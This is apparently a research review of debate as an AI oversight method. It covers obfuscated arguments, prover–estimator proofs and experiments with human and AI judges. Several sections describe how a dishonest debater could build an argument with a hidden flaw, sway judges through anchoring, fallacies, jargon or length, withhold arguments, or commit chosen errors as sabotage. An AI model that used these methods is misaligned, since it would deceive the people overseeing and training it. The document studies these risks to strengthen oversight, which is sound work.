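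The commenter is right about worst-case guarantees, but the sketch only needs evidence that the agent is not holding back much on research questions in a setting that tolerates some errors. That problem is narrower than detecting every possible schemer, but it is still unsolved. Experiments do not yet help much, because Kenton and colleagues left the effect of debate training on scheming to future work. Until someone has an exploration guarantee, it would be wrong to count debate as a defence against scheming.

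### Truthful answers and aligned actions

In the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, Julian Michael rejected the argument, sometimes made by advocates of debate, that truthfulness is all we need because people could ask a truthful model what it ought to do. He thought debate might lead a model to conclusions that a careful person would reach, but that nobody has a training signal for what a particular user really wants.

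Michael described two gaps. The specification gap is between what people ask for and what they want. An overseer who sees only the request cannot close it. Users could act as judges, but then the debaters would have to know each user's values to choose relevant arguments. The idealization gap is between what people think they want and what they would want after reflection. Michael said nobody knew how to close it, and a model might manipulate people into wanting the wrong thing. He proposed experiments in which an AI system helps people reflect and then revise their instructions.

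The sketch largely avoids this objection by claiming less. It defines honesty as giving correct answers, excludes questions that involve value judgments, and lists the step from honesty to alignment as an open problem. Correct answers may be most of what matters for an agent whose main output is a research paper, but they would not be enough for an agent that acts on behalf of many people. Funding debate supports a possible route to honest answers, and funders should not expect it to solve the rest of alignment.

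### Questions without an agreed answer

Dai raised a related worry about philosophy. Debaters might ask judges questions that people have never considered, which tend to confuse people or take them a long time to answer. Philosophers can also hold on to a bad argument for a long time after accepting it. A debate that depends on their judgment might then confidently settle on the wrong answer.

Irving compared human judgment to Newtonian physics, which is wrong in general but reliable within known limits. Debaters could argue that a question lies outside the range where human judgment is reliable, and the system could then decline to answer. Dai doubted that anyone could say where those limits lie in philosophy. Irving accepted that the approach would restrict how people could use the system, and that it would fail if competition between AI systems made it necessary to answer questions beyond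 those limits.

Another commenter distinguished questions that take a lot of work to answer from questions that have no correct answer, and put ethics in the second group. On this view, people have to settle ethical questions by deliberating about what they value, and should not expect a method for finding correct answers to do it for them.

That seems right about ethics, but experts also disagree on questions that don't involve value judgments. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), who include three of the sketch's four authors, point out in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that alignment researchers must decide, for instance, how much an experiment on a deliberately misaligned model reveals about the next real system. Breaking such a problem into parts can leave parts that are just as contentious. Debate also has no satisfactory way to combine many uncertain findings that may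 all be wrong for the same reason. These difficulties affect the research that the sketch's agent would do.

### Conditions to check

A developer relying on debate for the safety of a real system would have to check every condition below. A funder can accept much less, because gaps that look possible to close are reasons for research. The hope is also to combine debate with other evidence, so that the safety case does not rest on one argument.

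| Condition | Evidence to ask for | Support so far |
|---|---|---|
| The debaters are not passing up much reward | A method that reveals withheld arguments, even in models built to hide them | Experiments on simple cases; no guarantee |
| A dishonest debater cannot win with a hidden flaw | The share of real research questions that have stable arguments | Proof, under assumptions nobody has tested on such questions |
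| Judges are right about the questions debaters raise | Judges' accuracy on questions from trained debaters, not on a general sample | Partial; experiments also show systematic errors |
| The AI judge reproduces human judgment | Comparisons with people after debate training, including on unfamiliar questions | Neither proof nor experiment in the sketch |
| Training continues and the agent cannot interfere with it | Tests of the actual set-up, including attempts to tamper with it | Mathematical argument; no documented use in production |
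| The agent cannot commit enough errors for sabotage, even if it chooses where they fall | Estimates of the error rate and of *Z*, with tests by people trying to cause harm | Neither |
| Acceptable answers do not add up to harm | Checks for a consistent slant across many answers | Proof for one kind of steady bias |
| Correct answers are enough for the job | A list of the value judgments and disputed expert judgments that the work involves | Neither; the authors call it an open problem |

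## Whether a dishonest debater can hide the flaw in an argument

UK AISI's safety case assumes that debaters cannot win with obfuscated arguments. Experts still disagree about how serious a problem these arguments are. The evidence comes mostly from one set of experiments with people and a series of mathematical proofs.

### The 2020 experiments

Barnes and Christiano tested debate with people in every role. According to *Debate update*, researchers and paid contractors took part in debates on physics problems, including ones about an iceberg, a circular train track and a ball on a string. The first judges, hired through an online platform, often judged badly, at least partly because they were inattentive or reasoned poorly. The researchers therefore accepted only people who answered all five questions on a critical-reasoning test correctly and got at least one easy physics question wrong.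 The second condition ensured that judges could not solve the harder problems themselves.

Dishonest debaters kept finding new tricks, and the researchers changed the rules to stop them. At first, dishonest debaters could dodge questions and steer the debate away from the weak parts of their case. The researchers then required each debater to list their claims, and the debate continued on one disputed claim. Dishonest debaters could respond with claims that were all true but gave a misleading impression, which left their opponents with no false claim to attack. So the researchers also let the honest debater dispute whether the claims in that round favoured the dishonest debater's answer.

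Dishonest debaters also used vague terms early on and later chose whichever meaning suited them. Cross-examination is the fix, and it is easiest to apply to an AI model because developers can save a copy of the debater when it makes a statement. Its opponent can later question that copy, which has not seen the rest of the debate. A dishonest debater must then either settle every detail in advance or risk contradicting itself. People cannot be copied, so for human debaters the researchers proposed questioning a teammate who had read the debate only up to that statement.

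Scoring debaters by how often they win can reward overconfidence. If a claim has a 98% chance of being true, a debater who puts it at 99.99% will look more accurate than an honest opponent 98% of the time. The researchers therefore scored debaters on how accurate their probabilities were.

None of these rules stopped obfuscated arguments. To make one, a liar picks a claim that would probably be true if the liar's answer were right, and would have about an even chance of being true if that answer were wrong. The liar argues that the claim is true and that it supports the answer. The liar then defends the claim in the same way. After enough repetitions, the liar is either defending something true or has assumed enough false claims to support a false answer easily.

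The method works exactly in formal logic. To defend a false statement *F*, a liar picks a statement *A* that is as likely to be true as false, and asserts both *A* and "if *A*, then *F*". The second assertion is false if *A* is true, and the first is false if *A* is false. The liar can split both assertions again in a similar way to get four, of which exactly one is false. After ten rounds there are 1,024 assertions, only one of them false, and neither debater can tell which it is without knowing whether the statements the liar picked are true.

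Irving and others had warned that perfect play might be too hard to compute. Barnes and Christiano added that people could exploit this difficulty with arguments in ordinary language, and they thought they could build such arguments for every physics problem they had studied. Honest arguments could look much the same. Some had around 30 steps, with less than half of the argument written out, and a judge often had to be at least 99% sure about a single step to side with the honest debater.

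*Debate update* is good evidence that skilled people can construct obfuscated arguments, but weaker evidence about how often they would win with them, because it gives worked examples but no win rates. When a reader asked whether other experts had tried to find the flaws, Barnes replied, "Not systematically." Obfuscation was also less clearly helpful in debates without a fixed structure, because dishonest debaters already had other tricks.

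### One flaw in a thousand steps

Suppose Alice defends a false answer with a 1,000-step argument that depends on every step, and exactly one step is wrong. Bob has good reason to think the answer is false but no idea which step is wrong. He picks one at random to attack, and the judge checks it perfectly. Bob finds the flaw one time in 1,000, so Alice wins 99.9% of debates.

With *N* steps, Bob's chance of catching Alice in one debate is 1/*N*. If he picks a step at random each time, catching her takes *N* debates on average, and about 3*N* for a 95% chance. An honest Alice with a sound argument of the same length would win every debate. In this example, training would reward the truth only 0.1 percentage points more often than the lie. Detecting that difference would take thousands of debates on one question, which is more effort than having the judge check every step. A better judge would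 not help, since this one already makes no mistakes.

When Alice and Bob disagreed about the sum of 1,000 numbers, Bob avoided this problem because he could work out every subtotal. But a quick test can show that a number hundreds of digits long is not prime without revealing its factors. If Alice claims that such a number is prime, she can divide the possible factors into ranges and say that no range contains a factor. Bob knows from the test that she is wrong, but he would have to factor the number to pick the right range, and for the hardest cases no publicly known method can do that on ordinary computers in a reasonable time. Barnes and Christiano used a similar example only as an illustration, because a judge could learn to distrust arguments of that form. They found the physics arguments harder to tell from honest ones.

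An argument is much easier to check if it is robust, meaning that it tolerates some mistakes. Suppose Alice's conclusion can be false only if at least 200 of the 1,000 steps are wrong. If it is false, Bob has at least a one in five chance of finding a mistake by picking a step at random. Barnes and Christiano concluded that people should trust debate only with arguments that are short or robust. They believed many important decisions rest on arguments that are neither short nor robust.

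### Writing out the whole argument

One repair is to make Alice write out every step in a form a person could check, as in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*. Bob reads the whole argument and names one step he thinks is wrong, and the judge checks only that step. In the example above, Bob does 1,000 checks and the judge does one. Bob can check every step because the theory assumes he can predict how people would judge each one. The honest debater can then win even against a liar with unlimited computing power.

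The method also allows for disagreement between people. In the paper's example, Alice reviews studies of whether caffeine helps college students learn, and leaves one out because of a flaw in its methods. She estimates that three-quarters of people would agree with her about the flaw. If Bob objects, the developers ask human raters, and Alice wins if the share who agree with her is close enough to three-quarters.

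The number of human judgments needed does not grow with the length of the argument, but it can still be very large. In the proof, the judge takes 192*d*² log 100 samples, where *d* is 150 times a measure of how much small changes in people's judgments can change the conclusion. If that measure is 1, the judge needs about 20 million samples. The proof was meant to show that a fixed number is enough, not to find the smallest one, so it is a poor guide to how many judgments would be needed in practice.

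*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) measures the judge's work more directly, using debate query complexity, the smallest number of bits that a judge must read to decide a debate correctly. Suppose the question is what a circuit of about a million logic gates will output. Alice writes down the output of every gate, and Bob names one that she got wrong. The judge reads 23 bits in total, 20 to learn which gate Bob means and three for its output and two inputs. Doubling the size of the circuit adds one bit.

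More generally, they proved that for any problem debate can efficiently solve, the judge needs to read only a fixed multiple of log *n* bits, where *n* is the length of the question. If the answer depends on every bit of the question, the judge must read at least about log₂ *n* bits under any protocol. This is encouraging about how much human time debate would need, but it does not solve obfuscation. The result assumes debaters with unlimited computing power, who could always find the flaw, and the judge's time was not the problem in the thousand-step example.

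Writing out the whole argument also gives up much of the appeal of Irving and colleagues' original proposal, in which debaters could follow one path through an argument far too large to write down. For a big software change, Alice would have to explain how and why every piece of the code works. Some knowledge may not fit this format at all. *Debate update* points out that experts can often be justifiably 90% sure of something without being able to write out, in a reasonable time, an argument for it that a layperson could check.

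### Letting the opponent be unsure

Prover–estimator debate goes back to following one path. The difference is that Bob no longer has to find the flaw. Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025) explain the game in *Prover-Estimator Debate*:

1. Alice answers the question, and Bob estimates how likely it is that the claim is true.
2. Alice breaks the claim into parts.
3. Bob estimates how likely each part is to be true.
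4. Alice picks one part and says whether Bob's figure is too high, too low or about right.
5. They repeat this with the chosen part until it is simple enough for the judge to settle.

Alice gains if Bob's figure is wrong in the direction she named and loses if it is wrong in the other direction. The protocol checks his figure against his own new figures in the middle rounds and against the judge's answer in the last round. In the current version, the size of Alice's gain or loss depends on how far off Bob was, and the stakes rise each round.

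Suppose Alice splits a false claim into ten parts, one of which is false, and neither debater knows which. Bob gives each part a 90% chance of being true. If Alice picks a part and says 90% is too low, she is right nine times out of ten and gains 0.1 each time, but she loses 0.9 the tenth time. Her average gain is 0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0. The average is also zero if she says 90% is too high, so she cannot profit from the flaw because she does not know where it is.

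Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that more complicated obfuscation fails as well. For any strategy Alice might use, there is a Bob whose probabilities she cannot, on average, tell from the truth. The proof constructs this Bob by playing Alice against herself and correcting the probabilities wherever she can spot an error. Nobody could run this procedure on a hard question, because it needs the correct answers. The proof shows that a good enough Bob exists, but training would still have to find him. The proof's limit on Bob's computing power grows roughly eightfold with each extra part a claim is split into per round, so splitting claims into ten parts instead of three would multiply the limit by about seven million.

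A dishonest Bob can use the same trick against a true answer. Suppose all ten parts are true, but Bob says the whole claim is false and again gives each part a 90% chance of being true. His figures are consistent, because they would be right if exactly one part were false. Alice knows that every part is true, but she gains only 0.1 by saying Bob's figure is too low. If each part splits into ten more and Bob keeps doing this, after three rounds he is off by only one in 1,000.

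This is why the theorem needs stable arguments. An argument has stability *ρ* if, whenever each part has at most an *ε* chance of being wrong, the chance that the conclusion is wrong is at most *ρε*. A lower *ρ* is better. If a conclusion depends on ten parts all being true, *ρ* is 10, because each part could be wrong only 10% of the time but at different times, so that one part is always wrong.

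Suppose the claim is that most studies of a drug find that it works, and two-thirds of them do. A quarter of the favourable studies would have to be wrong to reverse the result, so *ρ* is 4. If only 50 of 99 studies are favourable, one mistake is enough to reverse it, so *ρ* is 50. With *d* rounds of splitting, an honest Alice can expect a reward of at least 1/*ρ*ᵈ⁺¹. For three rounds, that is 1/256 when *ρ* is 4 and about 1/6,000,000 when *ρ* is 50.

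The first version of the paper had an error in its main theorem, caused by the definition of stability. Three researchers who later joined as authors found and corrected it, and the July 2026 version uses the new definition. The main result survived, but the error shows that these proofs are easy to get wrong even before anyone applies them to real models.

### What the theorem assumes

According to Irving, the theorem requires that the argument be stable and compact, and that Alice know the correct answer to every claim that comes up. The theorem also requires Alice and Bob to have similar heuristics and abilities, although Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) argue in *How to Avoid Debate* that equal abilities may be unrealistic. Each of these assumptions is plausible only in some cases.

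| Assumption | A case where it is plausible | A case where it is not |
|---|---|---|
| Small doubts about the parts do not overturn the conclusion (stability) | Two-thirds of many independent drug studies are favourable | A mathematical proof that needs every line to be right |
| The argument is small enough to explore (compactness) | A dispute about software that comes down to which version of a library is installed | A translation by a model that learned the language only from patterns in a huge amount of text |
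| Alice can answer every claim that comes up | A coding agent that can run a test for each function | A physicist who trusts an approach because it feels right after many similar problems |
| Alice and Bob have similar abilities and heuristics | Two copies of one model, where Bob can read Alice's reasoning | A new model defending its work against an older, weaker one |

Stability and compactness can partly make up for each other. In a comment on the 2025 post, Barnes wrote that what matters is how quickly the debate produces evidence about which debater is lying. A short argument can be fairly unstable and still be easy to check, because it has few places where a debater could hide a flaw.

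Brown-Cohen and Irving also showed that honest debaters with enough independent evidence can always build a stable argument, using a method similar to a majority vote. But someone has to judge whether the evidence is independent. For example, three reports that rely on the same faulty dataset may look like three reasons to believe a claim when they are only one. Stable arguments also tend to have many parts, but the proof is practical only when each round has few.

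Barnes uses Christiano's translation example to argue that some knowledge cannot be justified by a compact, stable argument. A model could learn to translate between two languages without seeing any translated texts. It might translate a sentence correctly, but the evidence for its translation would be spread across so much text that no short list of claims could convey it.

### Whether better rules could remove the need for stability

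*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (October 2026) suggests that the rejection of true answers with unstable arguments is not specific to one protocol. It presents a simpler game for the same class of problems. Alice breaks her claim into parts and says which are true. If Bob shows that her argument is too sensitive to small errors, she loses. Otherwise, he picks one of the parts at random, using probabilities that suit the argument, and the debate continues on that part.

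Suppose Alice says two-thirds of studies support her when fewer than half do. At least a quarter of the studies she counts in her favour don't support her, so if Bob picks one of those she counts at random, he has at least a one in four chance of finding a false claim. After three such rounds, his chance of ending on a false claim is at least 1/64, and about 190 debates would give him a 95% chance of catching her. If there were instead only one flaw, reached by a single path through the three rounds, and each round had 99 studies to choose from, a random search would find it about once in 970,000 tries.

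In this game, honesty is the best strategy for both debaters on every question, whatever the other does. Prover–estimator debate guarantees only that lying fails on average over many questions, against a Bob who has adapted to that particular Alice. Debaters should therefore be easier to train in the new game.

The paper also proves that no protocol can do much better if the debaters and judge can learn about human judgment only by asking separate questions. All earlier theoretical work on debate models people this way. To handle unstable arguments efficiently, researchers would need to find and use some structure in how people judge, which is harder than inventing new rules for debate.

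Stability also weakens the case for having an opponent. Suppose a conclusion is wrong only if at least 5% of the judgments behind it are wrong. A person who checks 60 of them at random will miss the problem less than 5% of the time. Chen and colleagues use this idea to design protocols that need only one AI system. These protocols require the computation to be fully specified in advance, whereas debaters can decide how to divide a question as they go, so the two approaches do not cover the same problems. But the more often spot checks would be enough, the less a funder gains by paying for debate.

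### How serious the problem is

Jan Leike, then at OpenAI, wrote in 2023 that it was hard to see why obfuscated arguments had changed so many people's views so much. He had never seen good reason to expect debate or similar methods to keep working without limit. He did not expect obfuscation to be a big obstacle for a while in alignment research, one of the tasks that OpenAI most wanted AI to do.

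Barnes was impressed by the prover–estimator proof but did not think it should change people's minds much. In 2020 the problem was to tell a long honest argument from a long dishonest one. The new protocol rejects unstable arguments from honest and dishonest debaters alike. This stops the dishonest debater from winning, but Barnes did not think it solved the original examples. Pfau replied that most people who knew about the problem had probably not understood it that way, and that the proof should matter more to them.

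Pfau has the stronger argument on safety, since rejecting true answers does not train a model to deceive. Barnes is right that the rejected answers still matter, because developers under pressure to get results may stop using a method that rejects much of their best work.

Barnes has also become less certain that obfuscation is as general as it seemed in 2020. In the same discussion, Barnes thought it plausible that the recipe for making obfuscated arguments would not work for every claim, and that the honest debaters in the experiments could have relied more on independent lines of evidence.

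Leike's view is compatible with the 2020 conclusion because Leike was writing about some tasks in the near future, while Barnes and Christiano were writing about important decisions in general. Whether Leike was right depends on how many questions in alignment research have short or stable arguments. One reason for doubt is that, as Bowkis and colleagues point out, many findings in the field could be wrong for the same reason, which would undermine the independence that stability usually needs.

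Later experiments have not settled the matter. Irving wrote in 2025 that they had been too underpowered in various ways to detect the problem. If liars hid a flaw in one debate out of 20, judges' accuracy would fall by at most five percentage points, which is less than the margin of error of about eight points in an experiment with 100 debates and about 80% accuracy. The lack of obfuscation in such experiments is therefore only weak evidence that it is rare. Barnes wanted future experiments to test whether debate reaches the right answer very reliably, not just whether it beats a baseline by a statistically significant margin.

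### How obfuscation would show in data

In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) report the first attempt to train language models with prover–estimator debate. They trained models with 1 billion to 8 billion parameters, very small by current standards, on questions about long passages, and used stronger models to check the final claims. Training did not work. Bob's accuracy stayed at around 60%, Alice's reward stayed near or below zero, and in the main experiment training hardly changed her model. In a sample debate, the parts of her argument had little to do with the claim they were supposed to support.

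Guan and Hou attribute the failure to a mismatch between the incentives in the theory and what models can learn in training, and say that small scale does not fully explain it. Their experiment cannot establish this, because the models were too weak to break up claims sensibly. It is even weaker evidence about obfuscation, which they did not measure. They had no set of arguments with known hidden flaws, and an Alice that learns almost nothing will not learn to hide mistakes either.

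*FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat et al., 2026) is closer to what a direct test needs. Its datasets contain long solutions in medicine, mathematics, science, coding and the invented language Lojban, and experts have confirmed each solution or marked its errors. Researchers can use them to measure how often a model finds the flaw in an argument. However, experts could identify all of these errors, so the errors may be easier to find than the flaws in an obfuscated argument.

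If obfuscation were happening, the honest debater would be confident that an answer was wrong but unable to say where. They might be 95% sure that a 100-step argument fails while giving each step just under a 1% chance of being wrong. As arguments became longer, honest debaters would find the flaw less often and dishonest debaters would win more, even if judges remained accurate about individual steps. If the honest debater does point to the flaw and the judge still sides with the dishonest one, the judge is at fault, and a better judge might solve the problem. Both failures make dishonest debaters win more often, so win rates alone cannot distinguish them.

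If the theory behind prover–estimator debate holds, obfuscation would no longer let liars win, but it would lead debate to reject true answers, especially those that depend on long chains of steps. An experiment that counted only the false answers debate accepted would miss these errors and look like a success, so experimenters need to report both kinds of error.

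## Whether people judge better after a debate

An honest debater who finds a flaw still has to get the judge to recognise it. Since the 2020 experiments, several groups have tested how well people judge debates, usually by comparing debate with consultancy or with the judge's own first answer. People seem to judge more accurately after a debate, by roughly ten percentage points on unfamiliar factual questions. But they are still often wrong, and a debater can sway them through style alone.

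### Experiments with a hidden text

In the first experiments, Parrish and colleagues (2022) gave people hard reading-comprehension questions about long texts, along with a short debate over the answer. The debate lasted one turn in one experiment and two in the other, and neither version made people more accurate. But in a 2023 study by Michael and colleagues at New York University, debaters could read a text that the judge could not see, and judges did better with debate than with consultancy.

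*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes et al., 2024) used a similar set-up with AI debaters. Two copies of a model read a science-fiction story and argued for different answers to a question about it. In one version, the judge could question them after each round. People benefited substantially from these debates and were more accurate than AI judges in every version.

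Much of the benefit probably comes from the judge learning about a story that the debaters have read and the judge has not. Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it gives judges facts they lack, and less when they have to give up something they already believe. If so, these experiments provide stronger evidence that people can use quotations from a text than that they can follow reasoning beyond their own ability.

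### Debate compared with trusting the AI

It is also important to compare debate with simply accepting the AI's answer. *Confirmation bias* reports a preliminary experiment in which 192 people answered difficult two-option questions about contract law, the law of evidence, surgery and Lojban. Everyone could chat with an AI model (GPT-3.5), and half also saw a one-turn debate, with an AI-written argument for each answer. Those who saw the debates were right 73% of the time and the others 69%. The model alone was right 75% of the time, so people would have done at least as well by copying its answers. The debates were very short and the model was weak by current standards, so the experiment is only weak evidence about longer debates.

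The same researchers reanalysed a 2022 experiment in which people working with an AI model had outperformed both the model and people working alone. On factual questions, people sent an average of 4.5 messages when they ended up with the right answer and 5.6 when they ended up with a wrong one. Accuracy was highest when people sent no messages. People may have answered the questions they knew and deferred to the model on the rest. That would raise accuracy without any real checking, and it would not protect people when the model is wrong about something they know nothing about.

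Letting people do their own research did not solve this. In the main experiment, 106 freelancers checked a model's answers online over several weeks. They became more confident in those answers after their research, even when the answers were wrong.

### Correcting mistaken beliefs

Judges often have a view before the debate starts. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman et al., 2025) studied this using claims about COVID-19 and climate change, comparing judges with mainstream views to sceptics. Debate did better than consultancy, but many people already had strong opinions on these topics.

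Carro and colleagues published the largest such experiment so far in October 2026, with 507 human judgments on less familiar topics. They wrote 100 pairs of statements, each with one true and one false, about ten scientific and technological developments. One pair concerned American policy on supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s. The true statement was that the United States banned the flights, which held back an existing market. The false one was that it funded exploratory research and then decided the flights were not viable.

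Participants first said what they believed about the general topic, such as whether supersonic aircraft exist, and about half were wrong. They then chose between the two specific statements and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. Next, most read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, each of which made three arguments of up to 100 words, while others questioned a consultant. Participants then chose again.

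| What participants did | Right before | Right after | Switched to the right answer | Switched to the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questioned a consultant | 51.3% | 48.8% | 20.0% | 22.5% |
| Read a debate and answered the same question again | 41.3% | 57.6% | 20.7% | 4.3% |
| Read a debate and answered a related question | 50.6% | 58.4% | 20.2% | 12.4% |
| Read a debate, before discussing it with other people | 52.0% | 63.0% | 16.5% | 5.5% |
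| Read a debate, before discussing it with two AI models | 50.5% | 54.3% | 17.1% | 13.3% |

The headline result is the rise in accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, which was statistically significant (p = .028) after correction for the number of tests. But that group happened to start well below 50%, so its gain may overstate the effect. Two other groups had followed the same procedure up to that point, because their discussions came later. Among the 324 people in all three groups, accuracy rose from about 48% to about 59%, with 58 people switching to the right answer and 25 to the wrong one. If people had only been guessing again, those two numbers would have been about equal. The combined gain of ten points is smaller than the headline figure but comes from more than three times as many people.

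An accuracy of 59% is still low when there are only two options. Of the people in the headline group who had started with the wrong general belief, 20% chose the right statement before the debate and 44% afterwards, so most of them were still wrong. The five proprietary AI models that served as judges in the same study were right between 85% and 93% of the time before they saw any debate. Someone who copied one of them would have done better than the people who read the debates. Researchers study debate because people cannot always trust the AI's answer, but the experiment does not show that debate works better than trusting it on questions like these.

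The comparison with consultancy is more favourable to debate. Consultancy raised people's average confidence rating from 57 to 73, while their accuracy fell slightly. Debate raised confidence less, from 58 to 68, and accuracy rose too. Confidence after a debate was also a guide to accuracy. In a pooled sample, judges were right 61% of the time overall, but 75% of the time when they rated their confidence at 85 or higher. This supports Bowman's idea of letting judges decline to decide, though only 28% of the judgments met that threshold.

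Carro and colleagues also report, on weak evidence, that the benefit carried over to related questions. People who read a debate on one question and then answered another on the same topic were right 58.4% of the time, which was not significantly better than chance (p = 1.0 after correction). They note that this is close to the 57.6% for people who answered the same question again. But the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from 15 points in one direction to 13 in the other, so the experiment cannot show that the benefit transfers.

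Experts did not check the statements either. At least one that the researchers counted as true, that 3D printing has made it possible to fabricate human organs, is true only under some definitions of an organ. The questions also tested specialised knowledge and did not require long chains of reasoning, so a judge who benefited from these debates might not benefit from a debate about complicated research.

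### AI judges in the same experiment

Of the eight AI judges tested without any instructions about what to believe, only GPT-5.2 improved significantly, from 84.8% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a change that was not quite significant, and the small open model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. Much of the decline in the small models came from favoring whichever argument they read first. Llama-3.1-8B was right 83% of the time when the true side came first and 42% when it came second.

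To make the AI judges more like people with mistaken views, the researchers also told them what to believe about each general topic. Debate strengthened whichever belief GPT-5.2 had been given. Its accuracy rose from 86.4% to 99.5% when the belief was true and fell from 16.7% to 5.6% when it was false. Debate helped Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose accuracy with a false belief rose from 3.5% to 20.2%. These figures are hard to interpret because the researchers told the models both to answer from the assigned viewpoint and to change their minds if the arguments were strong enough, so a model that kept the false belief may just have been following the first instruction.

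The title *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* makes the contrast sound clearer than it is. The people knew little about the questions and had a lot to learn, whereas the proprietary models either could already answer most of the questions or responded as if they couldn't.

### Rhetorical tricks

In Carro and colleagues' debates, both sides had the same instructions and skill. But a debater trained to win might learn which ways of arguing appeal to people regardless of the truth. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) tested four such ways of arguing with 369 people.

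They used four detective stories with known solutions. One AI debater accused the real culprit and the other accused an innocent suspect, and the judge, who had not read the story, had to say who was guilty. For each story, the researchers made an ordinary debate and 16 altered versions in which one side used a trick:

- anchoring, which uses early information to colour how judges see what comes later;
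- logical fallacies, such as a false choice between two options;
- jargon that adds no substance;
- extra length.

The honest side used the trick in half of the altered debates, and the dishonest side used it in the other half. Each person judged one debate and earned a small bonus for naming the culprit.

The tricks moved judgments towards the side that used them by 8.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2), enough to turn an even split between the suspects into about 59% to 41%. The estimates for individual tricks ranged from 7 points for fallacies to 11 for length, but none was statistically significant alone, so it is unclear which tricks work.

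The study's design probably made the tricks look more powerful than they would be in a real debate. Before showing the altered debates to people, the researchers tested them on six AI models. They kept a debate only if the trick won over at least one model and put off none, and otherwise rewrote it. The 8.6 points are therefore an estimate for tricks that had already worked on an AI judge. This is a reasonable stand-in for a debater that has learned what works, but it doesn't show how often tricks succeed in general.

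The other feature is that the opponent could not respond to the trick. The researchers rewrote the speeches of the side that used it but left the other side's speeches as they were in the ordinary debate. An opponent in a real debate could point out that a long speech repeats itself or that an argument offers a false choice. The 88 people who correctly identified the side with the trick chose that side 48% of the time, compared with 63% for everyone else, which suggests that pointing out a trick might weaken its effect. But they answered the question about bias after reaching their verdict, so some may have called a side biased because they had already rejected it.

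Speaking order seemed to have a larger effect, but that result is harder to trust. People were right 63% of the time when the honest side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. However, the honest side always spoke first in two of the stories and always second in the other two, and the stories where it spoke first may have been easier. With only four stories, the study cannot separate the two explanations. Developers can easily deal with any order effect by showing the debate to different judges in different orders.

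### How the two results fit together

Carro and colleagues and Liu and colleagues measured different things, so their results don't conflict, even though the first seem to favor debate and the second seem to count against it. Carro and colleagues tested whether people are more often right after a debate than before it, while Liu and colleagues measured how much a trick changes the verdict compared with the same debate without the trick. Nobody in Liu and colleagues' experiment judged without a debate, so it cannot show whether even a manipulated debate is better than none.

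Both effects could easily be real. Suppose a fair debate raises accuracy from 48% to 59%, and that the effects add up. If only the liar used tricks, accuracy would fall back to about 50%, erasing most of the gain. If both sides used them, the tricks might largely cancel out, and the debate would still favour the truth. This calculation combines two very different tasks, so it is only a rough guide to scale, but it shows that a funder should care about the difference between how much tricks help liars and how much they help honest debaters. Liu and colleagues report a single pooled shift for the two, so that difference is unknown.

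Neither study tested debaters that had practised against human judges. Carro and colleagues told their debaters which statement to defend, and Liu and colleagues told theirs which trick to use. A debater trained that way could look for weaknesses that no researcher has thought to test, or adapt to a particular judge. The judges in both studies also lacked expertise. Experts would probably be harder to impress with jargon but might have firmer prior beliefs.

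*AI alignment is a human problem* (Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, 2026) lists five bottlenecks in human supervision. The two experiments deal with two of them, biased judgment and the difficulty of checking work beyond one's expertise. They provide little evidence about the other three, which are disagreements over values, limited attention, and the difficulty of reasoning about what would have happened otherwise. Limited attention could be especially important in practice, because someone supplying training rewards might judge hundreds of debates, while each participant judged only one short debate.

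### Errors that most judges share

Judges' random mistakes tend to average out in training, but debaters can learn to exploit systematic errors that judges make reliably on the same kind of question. Similarly, Bowkis and colleagues expect training to push the mistakes of AI research agents towards the ones that human reviewers are least likely to catch.

In *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, Irving proposed letting Bob overrule the judge on a small, fixed share of questions. In principle, Bob would have to say in advance which answers he would overrule, but the list would be far too long to write down, so Irving suggested saving a copy of Bob at the start and asking it about each question as it comes up. Developers could also ask the copy about a sample of ordinary questions to check that it does not overrule too many. The difficulty is that Bob must have thought through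 a great deal before the debate begins.

In the comments, Dai raised the opposite worry, that the rule might give Bob too much power. The human judgments relevant to any one question may be a tiny fraction of all possible judgments. Bob could then overrule all of them while staying within his allowance, and Alice would lose even when she was right. Prover–estimator debate has a similar drawback.

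The results on rhetoric point to another gap in Irving's rule, which assumes that people are wrong about a limited set of questions. Liu and colleagues found errors that depended on how a debater argued, and a debater can add length or jargon to an argument about almost anything. Another commenter on Irving's post said that people make more mistakes when they are tired, rushed or being manipulated, and that manipulation produces errors in a predictable direction. The rule could still work if each wording counted as a separate question, but people might then be wrong about much more than a small share of the questions debaters put to them.

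### Whether juries help

One remedy is to use several judges. Voudouris, Witte and colleagues (2026) argue in *Judge hacking in recursive debate protocols* that systematic errors could let dishonest debaters win and that diverse juries might reduce the risk. The classic argument for juries is Condorcet's theorem, which Abramowitz, Lev and Mattei restate in *Who Reviews The Reviewers?* If judges err independently and each is right more than half the time, adding judges makes the majority more accurate. Three judges who are each right 59% of the time would reach the right verdict about 63% of the time, and 101 such judges about 97%.

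The theorem also works in reverse. If each judge is right only 41% of the time, a majority of three is right about 37% of the time, and a bigger jury does even worse. A jury amplifies whatever tendency its members have, so it works well against random errors but poorly against a mistake that most people share.

The human data fit this pattern well. Carro and colleagues sorted 216 of their participants into 72 groups of three who had read the same debate, and counted their votes afterwards, though the groups did not act as real juries. The majority was right in 43.1% of groups before the debate and 62.5% after it, very close to what the theorem predicts for independent judges who are right 59% of the time. Giving more weight to confident judges raised the figure after the debate to 65.3%, the best result in the study. Both gains were significant (p = .028). But the two voting rules differ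 by only two groups out of 72, which is too few to show that weighting by confidence helps.

Most of the 20-point gain with voting therefore came from the debate and from a low starting point. Voting itself added about four points to the accuracy of a single judge, and it helped only the groups where most members had started with the right general belief. In those groups, the majority was right 83% of the time after the debate, compared with about 70% for individuals who held that belief. Where most members had started with the wrong belief, the majority was right 42% of the time, compared with about 44% for individuals.

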